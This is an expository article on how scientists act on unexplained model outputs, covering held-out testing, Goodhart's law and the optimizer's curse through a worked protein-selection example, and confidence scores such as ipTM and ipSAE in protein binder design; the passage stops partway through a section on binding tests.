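# Unexplained model outputs as decision inputs in science: Goodhart effects, feedback and automation bias

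## What it means to use a model's output as an input to research

A trained model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. It contains adjustable numbers, from a few dozen to billions. Training runs the program on cases with known answers and gradually changes those numbers until its answers are close to the known ones. The program can then take a new case and return a *model output*, such as a number, a label, a ranking, a molecular structure or a piece of text. The output becomes a *decision input* when it affects a researcher's next decision, such as which experiment to run, what to conclude or what to publish.

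Researchers often act on a model's output without an explanation of how the model produced it. Such an output is *unexplained* in a narrow sense. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. For example, a chemist may know exactly how a formula produced its figure and still not know why a protein binds.

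The running example is an invented laboratory that wants a protein that binds to a certain molecule. It has 10,000 candidate designs and enough money to make and test 100 of them. The *target*, the thing the laboratory cares about, is whether a candidate binds. The *gold-standard measurement* is the binding test at the bench, which is direct, trusted and expensive. A model scores every candidate at almost no cost, and the score is a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the target. If one candidate in a hundred binds, testing 100 at random finds one binder on average. If ten of the 100 top-scored candidates bind, the laboratory finds ten times as many binders for the same money, whether or not anyone can explain where the scores came from.

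### Testing a model on held-out data

A model can match its training examples simply by memorising them, so developers test it on cases they kept out of training. Suppose the laboratory has binding results for 5,000 proteins from earlier projects. It trains on 4,000 and holds back 1,000. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what this procedure licenses. The laboratory can calculate the empirical error:

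R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ the description of a held-out protein, yᵢ its measured result, n the number of held-out proteins, and ℓ a rule that turns a mismatch into a penalty (say 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one). The laboratory wants to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the cases the same source could supply. The average penalty on the held-out proteins can stand in for the expected error if those proteins played no part in building the model, are independent draws from the same population, and are numerous enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that looser versions of these conditions can suffice, but a team that keeps consulting the same test set while it adjusts its model, for example, may need a much larger set for the same certainty.

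If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out proteins, the laboratory can estimate its accuracy at 90%, give or take about two percentage points. With only 100, the margin is about six points.

The 90% is an average over proteins like those the laboratory has already tested. If the 10,000 new candidates come from a design program that did not exist when the laboratory collected its earlier results, the old and new proteins are different populations and the 90% may not hold for the new ones. Even if it does, the laboratory will act only on the top 1% of scores, which is ten proteins in a held-out set of 1,000. If five of those ten bind, the true hit rate at the top could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

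The test also doesn't show why the model succeeds. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that when training and test data come from the same distribution, every correlation that held in training, including accidental ones, also appears in testing. A model can therefore score well by responding either to something that makes proteins bind or to a quirk of how the old data were assembled. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to write down and defend the extra assumptions behind any claim that goes beyond performance on similar cases.

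### Ranking, replacing, advising

The protein laboratory wants to use its model to rank what to examine, and astronomers already use one this way. The ATLAS sky survey repeatedly photographs the night sky with four telescopes to find new points of light, such as exploding stars. Its software raises alerts, which astronomers check by eye. *The ATLAS Virtual Research Assistant* (Stevance, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that they checked 40,802 alerts between March and August 2024, of which 5.5% were the extragalactic events they were looking for. A model that rejected every alert would have been 94.5% accurate but useless, so the team instead measured what share of the good alerts landed near the top of the list. To find 95% of them, astronomers had to read the top 35% of the list when it was ranked by the survey's older score, but only the top 15% when it was ranked by the new model.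 In operation, the model cut the checking by 85%, and the survey lost less than 0.08% of its chances for follow-up observation.

The team also respected the conditions of held-out testing. It had trained its models on data up to 15 days after an alert, so it sends anything older back to a human. The test still has a weakness, because prototypes of the model were already discarding alerts while the team gathered its later data. Of the 11,058 validation cases for new alerts, 3,571 carry the label given to those automatic discards. If a prototype discarded a real supernova and no later check caught the mistake, the test would count that as a correct rejection. The team checks for such mistakes each week by comparing its discarded alerts with the international register of new transients.

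In structural biology, a model's output can be used in place of a measurement. Crystallographers find a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, computing a map of where the electrons are, and fitting atoms into the map. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's sequence, and its predictions for some 200 million sequences are publicly available. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of how well predictions can replace experiments, using 102 high-quality electron maps as the gold standard. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the structures that crystallographers had deposited. AlphaFold's predictions had helped to compute the maps, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

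In a wider set of 215 structures, AlphaFold's predicted backbone positions typically differed from the deposited ones by 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of most chemical bonds). Two crystal structures of the same protein with the molecules packed differently typically differ by 0.6 ångström. AlphaFold gives each link of the protein chain an informative confidence value, but one in ten links with very high confidence was still off by more than 2 ångströms. Errors of this size are acceptable for comparing distant evolutionary relatives, but probably not for studying exactly how a drug fits its pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and using experiments to settle the details.

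Hurricane forecasters use model output as advice. Their field is more an operational science than a research one, but it keeps unusually good records. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work. Its forecasters read them alongside conventional models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere, and then issue their own forecast. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says they use both because the two types of model make different kinds of errors. He also says that researchers are still working out why the AI models produce the answers they do.

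Hogsett asks the public to trust the official forecast, arguing that over many storms it beats any individual model. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the Center's *Forecast Verification Report* that the official Atlantic track forecasts for 2025 beat nearly every other forecast, but that Google DeepMind's model did slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Preliminary figures for 2026, up to 6 September, put that model ahead of the official track forecast again, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Forecasters are therefore using as guidance a model that nobody can fully explain and that is, for some purposes, slightly more accurate than they are.

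### Why an output goes unexplained

Some models, such as AlphaFold and the DeepMind hurricane model, are too complex for anyone to follow. A researcher can inspect every arithmetic step, but no one could explain from those steps why the model produced its output.

Other models are proprietary. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She reports that three simple rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predict rearrest about as well, so a secret model may not be complex. Proprietary models can also replace official measurements. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018. Scientists face the added problem that a vendor can change or withdraw its product. In *Computers can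 help us to do science*, Stevance asks what happens to a project when the company retires the version the project relied on and the new one returns different results.

Often nobody has examined the model. Burrell's *How the machine thinks*, a standard reference on the opacity of algorithms, lists technical illiteracy as a cause alongside secrecy and scale, but people with the skill to read a model also leave it unread. Rudin blames a widespread belief that intelligible models must be less accurate, which has led many researchers not to try to build one. This is her judgement as an experienced practitioner, and she gives no count. The ATLAS team did examine its model, a set of decision trees that use about two dozen named features, such as an object's position in the sky. The team scrambled the features one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. It found that four of them, all flags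 from a separate program that matches alerts against astronomical catalogues, were only hindering the model, and removed them. A team that skipped this test could have used the same kind of model without discovering the problem.

These reasons are worth separating because their remedies have little in common. Better methods for analysing neural networks will not reveal information that a company withholds, and disclosure by the company will not help when users could already examine a model but have not done so.

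### How common the practice is

The widest count so far is *From inference to prediction*, a June 2026 preprint by Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that named at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques in the title or abstract. They then labelled each technique by whether its purpose was inference or prediction, though some fit neither category. Inference means estimating how particular variables relate to an outcome in order to understand it; linear and logistic regression are the main examples. Prediction means getting the outcome right, with or without understanding it, and includes neural networks and large combinations of decision trees.

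In the 1990s such papers made up less than 2% of any broad domain of science. Over the whole period they account for 15% of publications in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine. Logistic regression is still the most common technique, at 11% of the collection. But since about 2015 deep learning (neural networks with many layers) has grown faster than the scientific literature in every domain, while the two regressions have lost share. Méndez Isla and colleagues see two waves. From 2015 to 2021 researchers took up deep networks that were too complex to follow, though they trained these networks themselves and could describe them in a methods section. After 2022 the fastest growth came from commercial language models, which are proprietary and let the researcher control little beyond the prompt.

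They describe this as prediction displacing inference, especially in health and social science. Their figures show that prediction has grown faster than inference, but it is less clear that it has displaced it. A technique's share of the collection falls whenever other techniques grow faster, even if researchers use it as much as before. They try to correct for this with a relative growth rate, but they define it as the growth of a technique's *share of the machine-learning collection* divided by the growth of the whole domain's literature. Suppose a domain's literature grows by 5% a year, its regression papers also grow by 5%, and its machine-learning papers grow by 15%. Regression's share of the domain's literature hasn't changed, but its rate is 0.87, below the value of 1 that marks parity. The comparison of individual fields before and after 2015 also shows regression steady or slightly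 up in the social sciences, business and economics.

A count of publications also cannot show how researchers used a model's output. A paper that invents a neural network counts the same as one that uses a network to choose experiments, and half the collection comes from computer science and engineering, where researchers develop these techniques. The labels describe techniques rather than how they are used, so the ATLAS model would count as opaque prediction even though its makers analyzed it feature by feature. The study establishes that predictive models are now ordinary tools across the sciences, but nobody has counted how many research decisions rest on their unexplained outputs.

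### Five problems in one laboratory

A held-out test scores a model in isolation, by its average performance on stored cases. The protein laboratory will use the model differently, which can cause five separate problems even if the test was flawless.

When the laboratory keeps the top 100 of 10,000 candidates, it favours those whose scores happen to be too high, so the score becomes a less reliable guide to binding among the candidates it selects (a Goodhart effect). The model may also have been accurate for the wrong reason, for example because most binders in the old data came from one protein family, and that link may not hold for the new designs. After testing the 100, the laboratory may record the scores of the other 9,900 as if they were measurements, and publish a conclusion about what makes proteins bind, with error margins that leave out the model's errors. Using the scores can also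 affect later results. If a type of protein scores badly and gets no funding, nobody improves it, and its record of failure then seems to confirm the score. Finally, a biochemist who would normally have noticed that candidate 37 will clump in solution may approve it because its score is high (automation bias).

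## Goodhart's law: what happens to a score when one selects on it

The protein laboratory selects 100 of its 10,000 designs for testing. The ratio of candidates to selected designs, here 100 to 1, is a measure of *selection pressure*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy that works well in general becomes less reliable under such pressure. It is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

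### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Central banks use such regularities to try to steer an economy, for example the relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in circulation. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more heavily officials rely on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say Campbell arguably came first. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics*, traces the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 work on the unintended consequences of deliberate action. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*,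 credit the law's popular wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it famous a year later.

Goodhart's own version is the better guide for the laboratory. It concerns regularities, the links between something people can measure and something else they want. Goodhart advised on the 1989 law that introduced inflation targeting in New Zealand, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that a vaccination program that aims to reduce smallpox cases does not make the number of cases a bad measure of smallpox. A reader replied under the post that nobody counts smallpox cases directly either, only detected or reported ones, so the difference between measuring a target and measuring something linked to it is one of degree. The model's score is much more exposed to Goodhart's law than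 the laboratory's binding test, because the test measures something very close to the target, while the score is connected to binding only by a regularity in old data.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. An astronomer who lists the brightest objects in a grainy image will include some that look bright only because noise raised their measured brightness.

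The *extremal* variant occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. The model may have been too simple, as when a researcher fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the observed range, or the world may behave differently at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, so the highest readings no longer match the damage the wind does. The protein model was trained on ordinary proteins, and it may give its highest scores to designs that resemble none of them.

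A *causal* failure requires someone to intervene rather than just select. A developer may use a good model of wind speeds to choose a site, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind. Or suppose long proteins bound more often in a laboratory's old data, but only because one project had studied a family that was both long and good at binding. Lengthening new designs will then raise their scores without improving their binding.

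The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own goals. Universities and funders use citation counts as a proxy for good science, and a scientist who knows this can collect citations without doing better science.

A laboratory that only ranks a fixed list of designs faces the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. If it starts altering designs to improve their scores, it also faces the causal variant.

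### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have worked out the regressional variant in detail. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. If three options are worth the same and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate will be 0.85 points too high on average. With ten options, it will be 1.54 points too high.

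Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not depend on the shape of the errors. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value, and compare the option chosen with the one that is truly best:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is best does not depend on them. The chosen option's error therefore averages zero or more.

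The average disappointment is largest when the options are equally good. If the three true values lie one point apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54 points. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced that figure to a mistake in their simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly than they first reported as the true values move apart. It also shrinks when the options share their errors. If a model overrates every protein by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and selecting the top-scoring protein adds no further overestimate.

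Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Ben-Haim asks where those expectations would come from, and *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing which charitable projects to fund, argues that such corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is poorly understood. The protein laboratory is better placed to make them because it has measured 5,000 earlier proteins and can check by how much their high scores were overestimates. Companies that run many experiments are also better placed. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a correction of this type beat existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

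The winner's curse is particularly harmful when researchers use a model to choose decisions and then use a model to estimate their benefit. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked for this practice in ten years of the journal *Management Science*. They found 55 papers in which researchers fitted a model to data, used it to find better decisions and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's estimate, and in 35 it came from the same model used to choose the decisions.

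They simulated the placement of refugees in cities to see how large the error could be. Published studies estimate that algorithms could raise employment in this setting by 22% to 75%. In the simulated data, no placement rule could do better than random assignment, but a published method still estimated a gain of about 60%. This error can occur despite the usual safeguards: accuracy on held-out data, good calibration, random historical placements, and separate models for choosing placements and evaluating them. Models of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases, so the second model tends to overestimate the same placements as the first.

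The simulation proves that a gain of this size can be spurious, but not that the published gains are. One of the teams behind the refugee studies has since begun to estimate its gains without a model, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising. Being able to read a model does not remove the curse, and most of the 53 papers relied on simple statistical models that anyone in the field could read. Only five used black-box machine learning.

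### Selecting 100 proteins from 10,000

Suppose each of the laboratory's designs has a *quality*, such as how tightly it binds, and a score equal to that quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across all 10,000 designs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71.

The top 100 designs have an average score of about 3.77. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of a high score on average, and the 100 designs have an average quality of about 1.88. If the laboratory could select on quality directly, its best 100 would have an average quality of 2.67. Within the selected 100, the correlation between score and quality drops to about 0.30, because their scores are close together while their qualities still differ widely.

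This is a clear Goodhart effect, but the selection still works very well. Designs picked at random would have an average quality of 0. About 27 of the selected 100 are among the 100 truly best designs, compared with one if the 100 were picked at random. The laboratory goes wrong only if it takes the scores at face value, by expecting a quality of 3.77 or assuming the design ranked 5th is much better than the one ranked 60th.

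Halving every score corrects the expected quality but doesn't change the ranking. Correcting the scores changes the ranking only if the model is less certain about some designs than others. For example, a design that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 1.

Now suppose the model mistakenly adds 10 points to the score of one design in a hundred because of a feature unrelated to quality. The best of the other 9,900 designs will score about 5.5, so the 100 designs with that feature take nearly every place in the top 100. Their average quality is near zero, about what the laboratory would get by choosing designs at random.

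The usual statistics give little sign of this. The rank correlation between score and quality over all 10,000 designs falls only from 0.69 to 0.68. The ordinary correlation, which is more sensitive to extreme values, falls from 0.71 to 0.58, which many laboratories would still consider good. If only the new designs have the feature, a test on old proteins would not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 new designs would contain about ten flawed ones, and these would take the top ten places by score. The laboratory would find the problem if it measured those ten and looked at them separately.

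How much damage the flaw does depends on how many designs the laboratory keeps:

| Designs kept (of 10,000) | Average quality without the flaw | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 500 | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| 200 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.88 | about 0 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

Harder selection always helps without the flaw, but with it, average quality rises only until the laboratory keeps about 500 designs, then collapses. Quality recovers in the last row because all the designs still in contention have the flaw, so they all get the same extra 10 points and differences in score reflect differences in quality again.

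A laboratory that can run 100 tests could therefore choose 100 designs at random from the top 500. This raises the average quality of the tested designs from zero to 1.22 if the flaw exists, but lowers it from 1.88 to 1.46 if it doesn't. The better policy depends on how likely such a flaw is, and the laboratory cannot determine that from the score.

### When harder selection helps, stops helping or harms

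El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same equation, score = quality + error, to study what happens as one keeps an ever smaller fraction of candidates. The result depends on the *tails* of the quality and error distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare in each.

If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the selected candidates falls toward zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly, and average quality keeps rising. In the protein example, if the laboratory kept only the best-scoring one in a million, the correlation would still be just under 0.2 and average quality would be 3.5.

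Suppose instead that quality can only lie between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, so that each additional point of error is rarer by the same factor. Once the threshold is above 1, the maximum quality, raising it by another point eliminates the same proportion of good and bad candidates. The mix of survivors therefore stays the same, and stricter selection only discards more candidates without improving the quality of those that remain.

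Errors that follow a *power law* are worse. Doubling the size of an error makes it rarer by a fixed factor, so very large errors are comparatively common. If passing requires a score of 100, a candidate of quality 1 needs an error of 99 and a candidate of quality 0 needs an error of 100. Errors of these two sizes are almost equally likely, so quality hardly affects who passes. As the passing score rises, the average quality of those who pass first improves, then falls back to what random choice would give.

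Quality can also have a thick tail, and the result then depends on whether its tail or the error's is thicker. If a few candidates are vastly better than the rest and errors of that size are much rarer, the highest scores mostly belong to the best candidates, and the correlation between score and quality among the selected candidates approaches 1. This qualifies Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that an inexact metric must diverge from its goal in the tail. The top scores still contain some error, but it can become negligible compared with the differences in quality.

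El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. By this rule, a user should keep about half of the candidates even with a correlation of 0.9, and would need a correlation of 0.99995 to keep only the top 1%. The rule makes sense for errors with thick tails, but it would rule out any selection in the protein example, where the errors are normal and selection raises average quality from 0 to 1.88.

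Researchers define weak and strong Goodhart effects differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi redefine both terms and add a third. In a *benign* effect, the proxy loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In a *weak* effect, the goal stays below its maximum, and in a *strong* effect, it falls to its minimum. The power-law case above, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong, is weak under these definitions. The unflawed protein example is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi's proof for normal distributions assumes that quality varies more than error, whereas the two vary equally in the example. The result still holds there because average quality is half the average score whatever cutoff the laboratory sets.

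Most of these results assume that errors are unrelated to quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how much the results depend on this assumption by constructing a case where the error averages zero at every level of quality, but very large errors are more common among bad candidates. Selecting hard enough on the score then makes average quality infinitely bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a milder case, in which quality cannot fall below zero and low-quality candidates tend to have larger errors. Harder selection pushes quality towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is *thinner*, so thicker tails are not always more dangerous when errors and quality are linked. In the protein example, if the flawed feature also disrupts folding, so that flawed designs have an average quality of −1, the top 100 will average about −1, clearly worse than a random pick.

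These theorems mostly describe the limit of infinitely hard selection, whereas the laboratory selects one in a hundred. The table shows that a flaw worth exactly 10 points ruins selection at that selection rate, even though it does not give the error a power-law tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, but they could not prove the pattern and present it with caveats about the computation. A laboratory also cannot easily find out which case it is in, because data are scarce in the tails.

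A high correlation between a measure and a goal across all candidates is weak evidence that the top-scoring candidate will do well on the goal. A toy simulation of a content recommender by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows this. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored them with a measure that underestimated how easily users become addicted. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the algorithm with the best score achieved 986 on the goal, when the best available would have achieved 56,539. They don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

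### Is this only regression to the mean?

If a class takes two tests, the students with the highest marks on the first will on average score lower on the second, because some of them were lucky the first time. Statisticians have known about this effect, called regression to the mean, since the nineteenth century, and a sceptic could say that Goodhart's law is just a new name for it.

This is correct for the regressional variant, which has been renamed several times. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that a paper of his gave much the same analysis as Smith and Winkler's a year after theirs, and that other researchers have cited his paper three times in about twenty years.

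Correcting for regression to the mean does not fix a flawed score. A laboratory that halves its scores, because that fits most of its data, will expect a design with a score of 10 to have a quality of 5, when such designs average about zero. The correction fails because it assumes that the relationship seen among ordinary designs continues at the top. Regression towards the mean also cannot make a selected group worse than average, which is what happens when the designs that the flawed score overrates are also bad ones. Nor does it explain cases where a real relationship stops holding once someone acts on it, as when windmills slow the wind.

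If the score's only problem is noise, the laboratory can correct its expectations with arithmetic and keep testing the top-scored designs. An extremal failure requires new measurements of designs at the top of the list, or a less strict cutoff.

### Does the law need people who game the measure?

Goodhart's law applies even to things that cannot respond to being scored, such as proteins. Its best-known examples involve people, such as teachers who teach to the test. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on EU law and recommender systems, says a measure fails only because people change their behaviour in response to it, which would exclude proteins.

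Nobody in the worked example adapts to the score, but it still fails, because selection is enough when some candidates have large errors. Scores can also fail in human institutions without anyone cheating. Braganza discusses a model of science that its creators, Smaldino and McElreath, treat as an instance of Goodhart's law. In the model, laboratories whose methods yield more publications produce more successors, so sloppy methods can spread even if every scientist is honest. People who adapt to a score make the problem worse, because they can produce high-scoring errors that would otherwise be rare. A computer program that generates designs to maximise the score can do the same without any intention to deceive.

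In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) try to explain all of this with one theory, which they call *proxy failure*. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects on an imperfect proxy, this creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They apply the theory to brains, economies and ecosystems. The dead rats of the title come from colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid for proof of killed rats and some residents started breeding rats. John and colleagues stress that the failure is often only partial.

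The journal printed about twenty commentaries with the article. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024) finds the case for a single underlying phenomenon convincing and applies the theory to the measurement of animal welfare. Others doubted the examples belong together. Some biologists replied that runaway sexual selection and the competition among newborn marsupials are not failures. Another critic thought the count of dead rats was less a faulty proxy than part of an exploitative colonial regime.

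The objection most relevant to research concerns heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to make quick decisions. Heuristics also rely on proxies, but feedback does not make them less reliable, perhaps because nobody involved has a conflicting goal. A laboratory that ranks a fixed list of 10,000 designs once is in much the same position. Its score is a weaker guide among the top 100 than across the whole list, but using the score has not made it any worse, because the pressure John and colleagues describe has not had time to affect it.

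The pressure appears when the laboratory works in rounds. Suppose it scores 10,000 designs, keeps the top 100 without testing them, and makes 10,000 variants of them for the next round. If the variants inherit the flaw, it spreads from 1% of the designs to nearly all of them in one round, even though no one is gaming the score. A flaw that every design shares, however, raises all the scores equally, so the score can again rank the designs by quality. The failure is therefore partial, as John and colleagues would expect. The laboratory has wasted a round of selection and will believe that its proteins have improved by about ten points until it tests some at the bench.

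## Choosing what to test: proteins, molecules and materials picked by a score

In the invented protein laboratory, a flaw in one design in a hundred was enough to make selection by score worthless. Real laboratories now choose proteins, drug molecules and crystals by score, and some have made the ones they chose and published the measurements. In protein design, the Goodhart effect is present but mostly mild. Filtering on a model's confidence finds many more binders, but the score is less informative among the designs that pass. For drug molecules and crystals, the evidence is harder to interpret because researchers have often checked a model's choices with another model or calculation rather than by experiment.

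### Confidence as a proxy for binding

Designers of protein binders commonly work in three steps. A generator such as RFdiffusion proposes a backbone, the path the protein chain takes through space. A second program, usually ProteinMPNN, picks a sequence of amino acids (residues) likely to fold into that shape. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold then predicts how the protein and its target fit together, and the designers keep the proteins with the highest confidence scores. They reason that a protein is more likely to bind if the predicted fit has a high score. But the score estimates the error in the predicted structure, not how tightly the two proteins bind. *CONFIDE* (2025) warns that a predictor can give high confidence to a structure far from the real one, which can lead a drug project to pursue the wrong candidates.

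The common confidence scores are based on the *predicted aligned error*, or PAE, which *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* (Dunbrack, 2025) explains. When the predicted structure is laid over the true one so that residue i coincides in both, the aligned error of residue j is the distance between its predicted and true positions. The true structure of a new design is unknown, so AlphaFold estimates this distance for every pair of residues. If i belongs to the binder and j to the target, a low PAE means that AlphaFold predicts little error in how the two proteins sit relative to each other.

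The score *ipAE* is the average PAE over pairs of residues on different proteins, so lower is better. The score *ipTM* converts each error into a number between 0 and 1 before averaging. For proteins A and B it is approximately:

ipTM(A→B) = max over i in A of [ mean over j in B of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ/d₀)²) ]

Here d₀ is a distance that grows with the length of the proteins and is about 8 ångströms for 500 residues. At that length, a pair with an error of 8 ångströms contributes 0.5. AlphaFold calculates the score in both directions, A→B and B→A, and reports the higher.

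ipTM averages over the whole protein, including disordered, floppy parts that never touch the other protein. Dunbrack gives the example of KRAS and RAF1, two human proteins that bind each other. Their ipTM is 0.9 when the input contains only the binding parts. Adding 120 disordered residues to each lowers it to 0.59, although the predicted contact is the same. His alternative, *ipSAE*, counts only residue pairs whose PAE is below a cutoff, such as 15 ångströms, and calculates d₀ from the number of residues that remain. It gives 0.8 for the longer proteins. Some designers use a stricter version, ipSAE_min, which takes the lower of the scores for the two directions.

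A score also depends on how the designer runs the predictor. Paladugu and Alam (2026), in *Computational De Novo Design of Miniprotein Candidate Neutralizers*, scored the same 50 designs in two ways. The average confidence in the binder's own fold was 30 out of 100 when they gave the predictor only the sequence, and 86 when it started from the designed structure. They treat the low figure as an artefact. That is reasonable, but starting the predictor from the designed structure also biases its prediction towards that structure.

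### Using one model to generate and to judge

BindCraft, a popular design program, merges the steps by starting from a sequence and repeatedly changing it to raise AlphaFold2's confidence. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa and colleagues (2025) report that between 10% and 100% of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. Other programs search for high scores while they generate designs. In *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute*, Didi and colleagues (2026) score half-finished designs with a structure predictor and continue only the promising ones. They derive the score that guides the search from their criteria for counting a finished design as a computational success, so a high computational success rate partly shows that the search is good at raising the score.

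Optimising a score is riskier than ranking a fixed list, because it can produce overrated designs that would otherwise be rare. In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that a program optimising a score settles on sequences that a predictor rates highly but that make no biophysical sense. They did not compare optimised designs with others to test this, and leave that to future work.

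Paladugu and Alam's project shows how hard the risk is to rule out by computer. They wanted a binder for part of IL-23, a protein involved in bowel inflammation. The conventional three-step method produced 972 designs, none of which reached an ipSAE of 0.6, their threshold for a reliable contact. BindCraft produced 50 accepted designs, and 42 reached the threshold. BindCraft and the ipSAE scores used here both rely on AlphaFold2, and they concede that this could modestly favour BindCraft. They therefore compared contact area and hydrogen bonds, which do not depend on AlphaFold's confidence. On these measures, twenty of the better conventional designs did worse than five selected BindCraft designs. This supports the claim that the conventional designs were poor, but they tested none in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether the BindCraft designs bind.

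One remedy is to score the designs with a model that played no part in generating them. A new score calculated from the generating model's output is not an independent check. *BindEnergyCraft* (2025) introduces such a score and acknowledges that it inherits the failures of the underlying confidence model. Liu and colleagues warn that even a different model may share the first one's errors if it comes from a similar family. The second model also stops being independent once designers start revising their proteins to raise the score it gives.

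Checking designs with a second, independent predictor takes more computing time. Liu and colleagues found that for four of the five generators based on diffusion (the technique behind RFdiffusion), choosing and evaluating sequences took more than 85% of the computing time, almost all of it for evaluation. A second predictor as slow as the first would nearly double the total. A smaller predictor can reduce the added time, and one that they tried filtered designs about as well as its full-size version.

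An independent judge can also miss a flaw that the generator introduces. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, a study of binders for engineered immune cells, found that designs from an RFdiffusion workflow, which used separate models to generate and judge them, contained more alanine, an amino acid with a very small side chain, than those from BindCraft. Its authors reason that the extra alanine leaves the contact surface poorly packed, so the designs pass the usual confidence checks but still bind badly.

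### What the binding tests found

The strongest reason to use confidence scores is that they have raised laboratory success rates. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett and colleagues (2023) generated about two million designs for each of four targets. For each target, they tested about 15,000 designs chosen by older, physics-based filters and about 5,000 with an AlphaFold2 ipAE below 10. Paladugu and Alam put the improvement from this kind of filter at roughly tenfold. The AlphaFold2 group also had to pass other filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ipAE.

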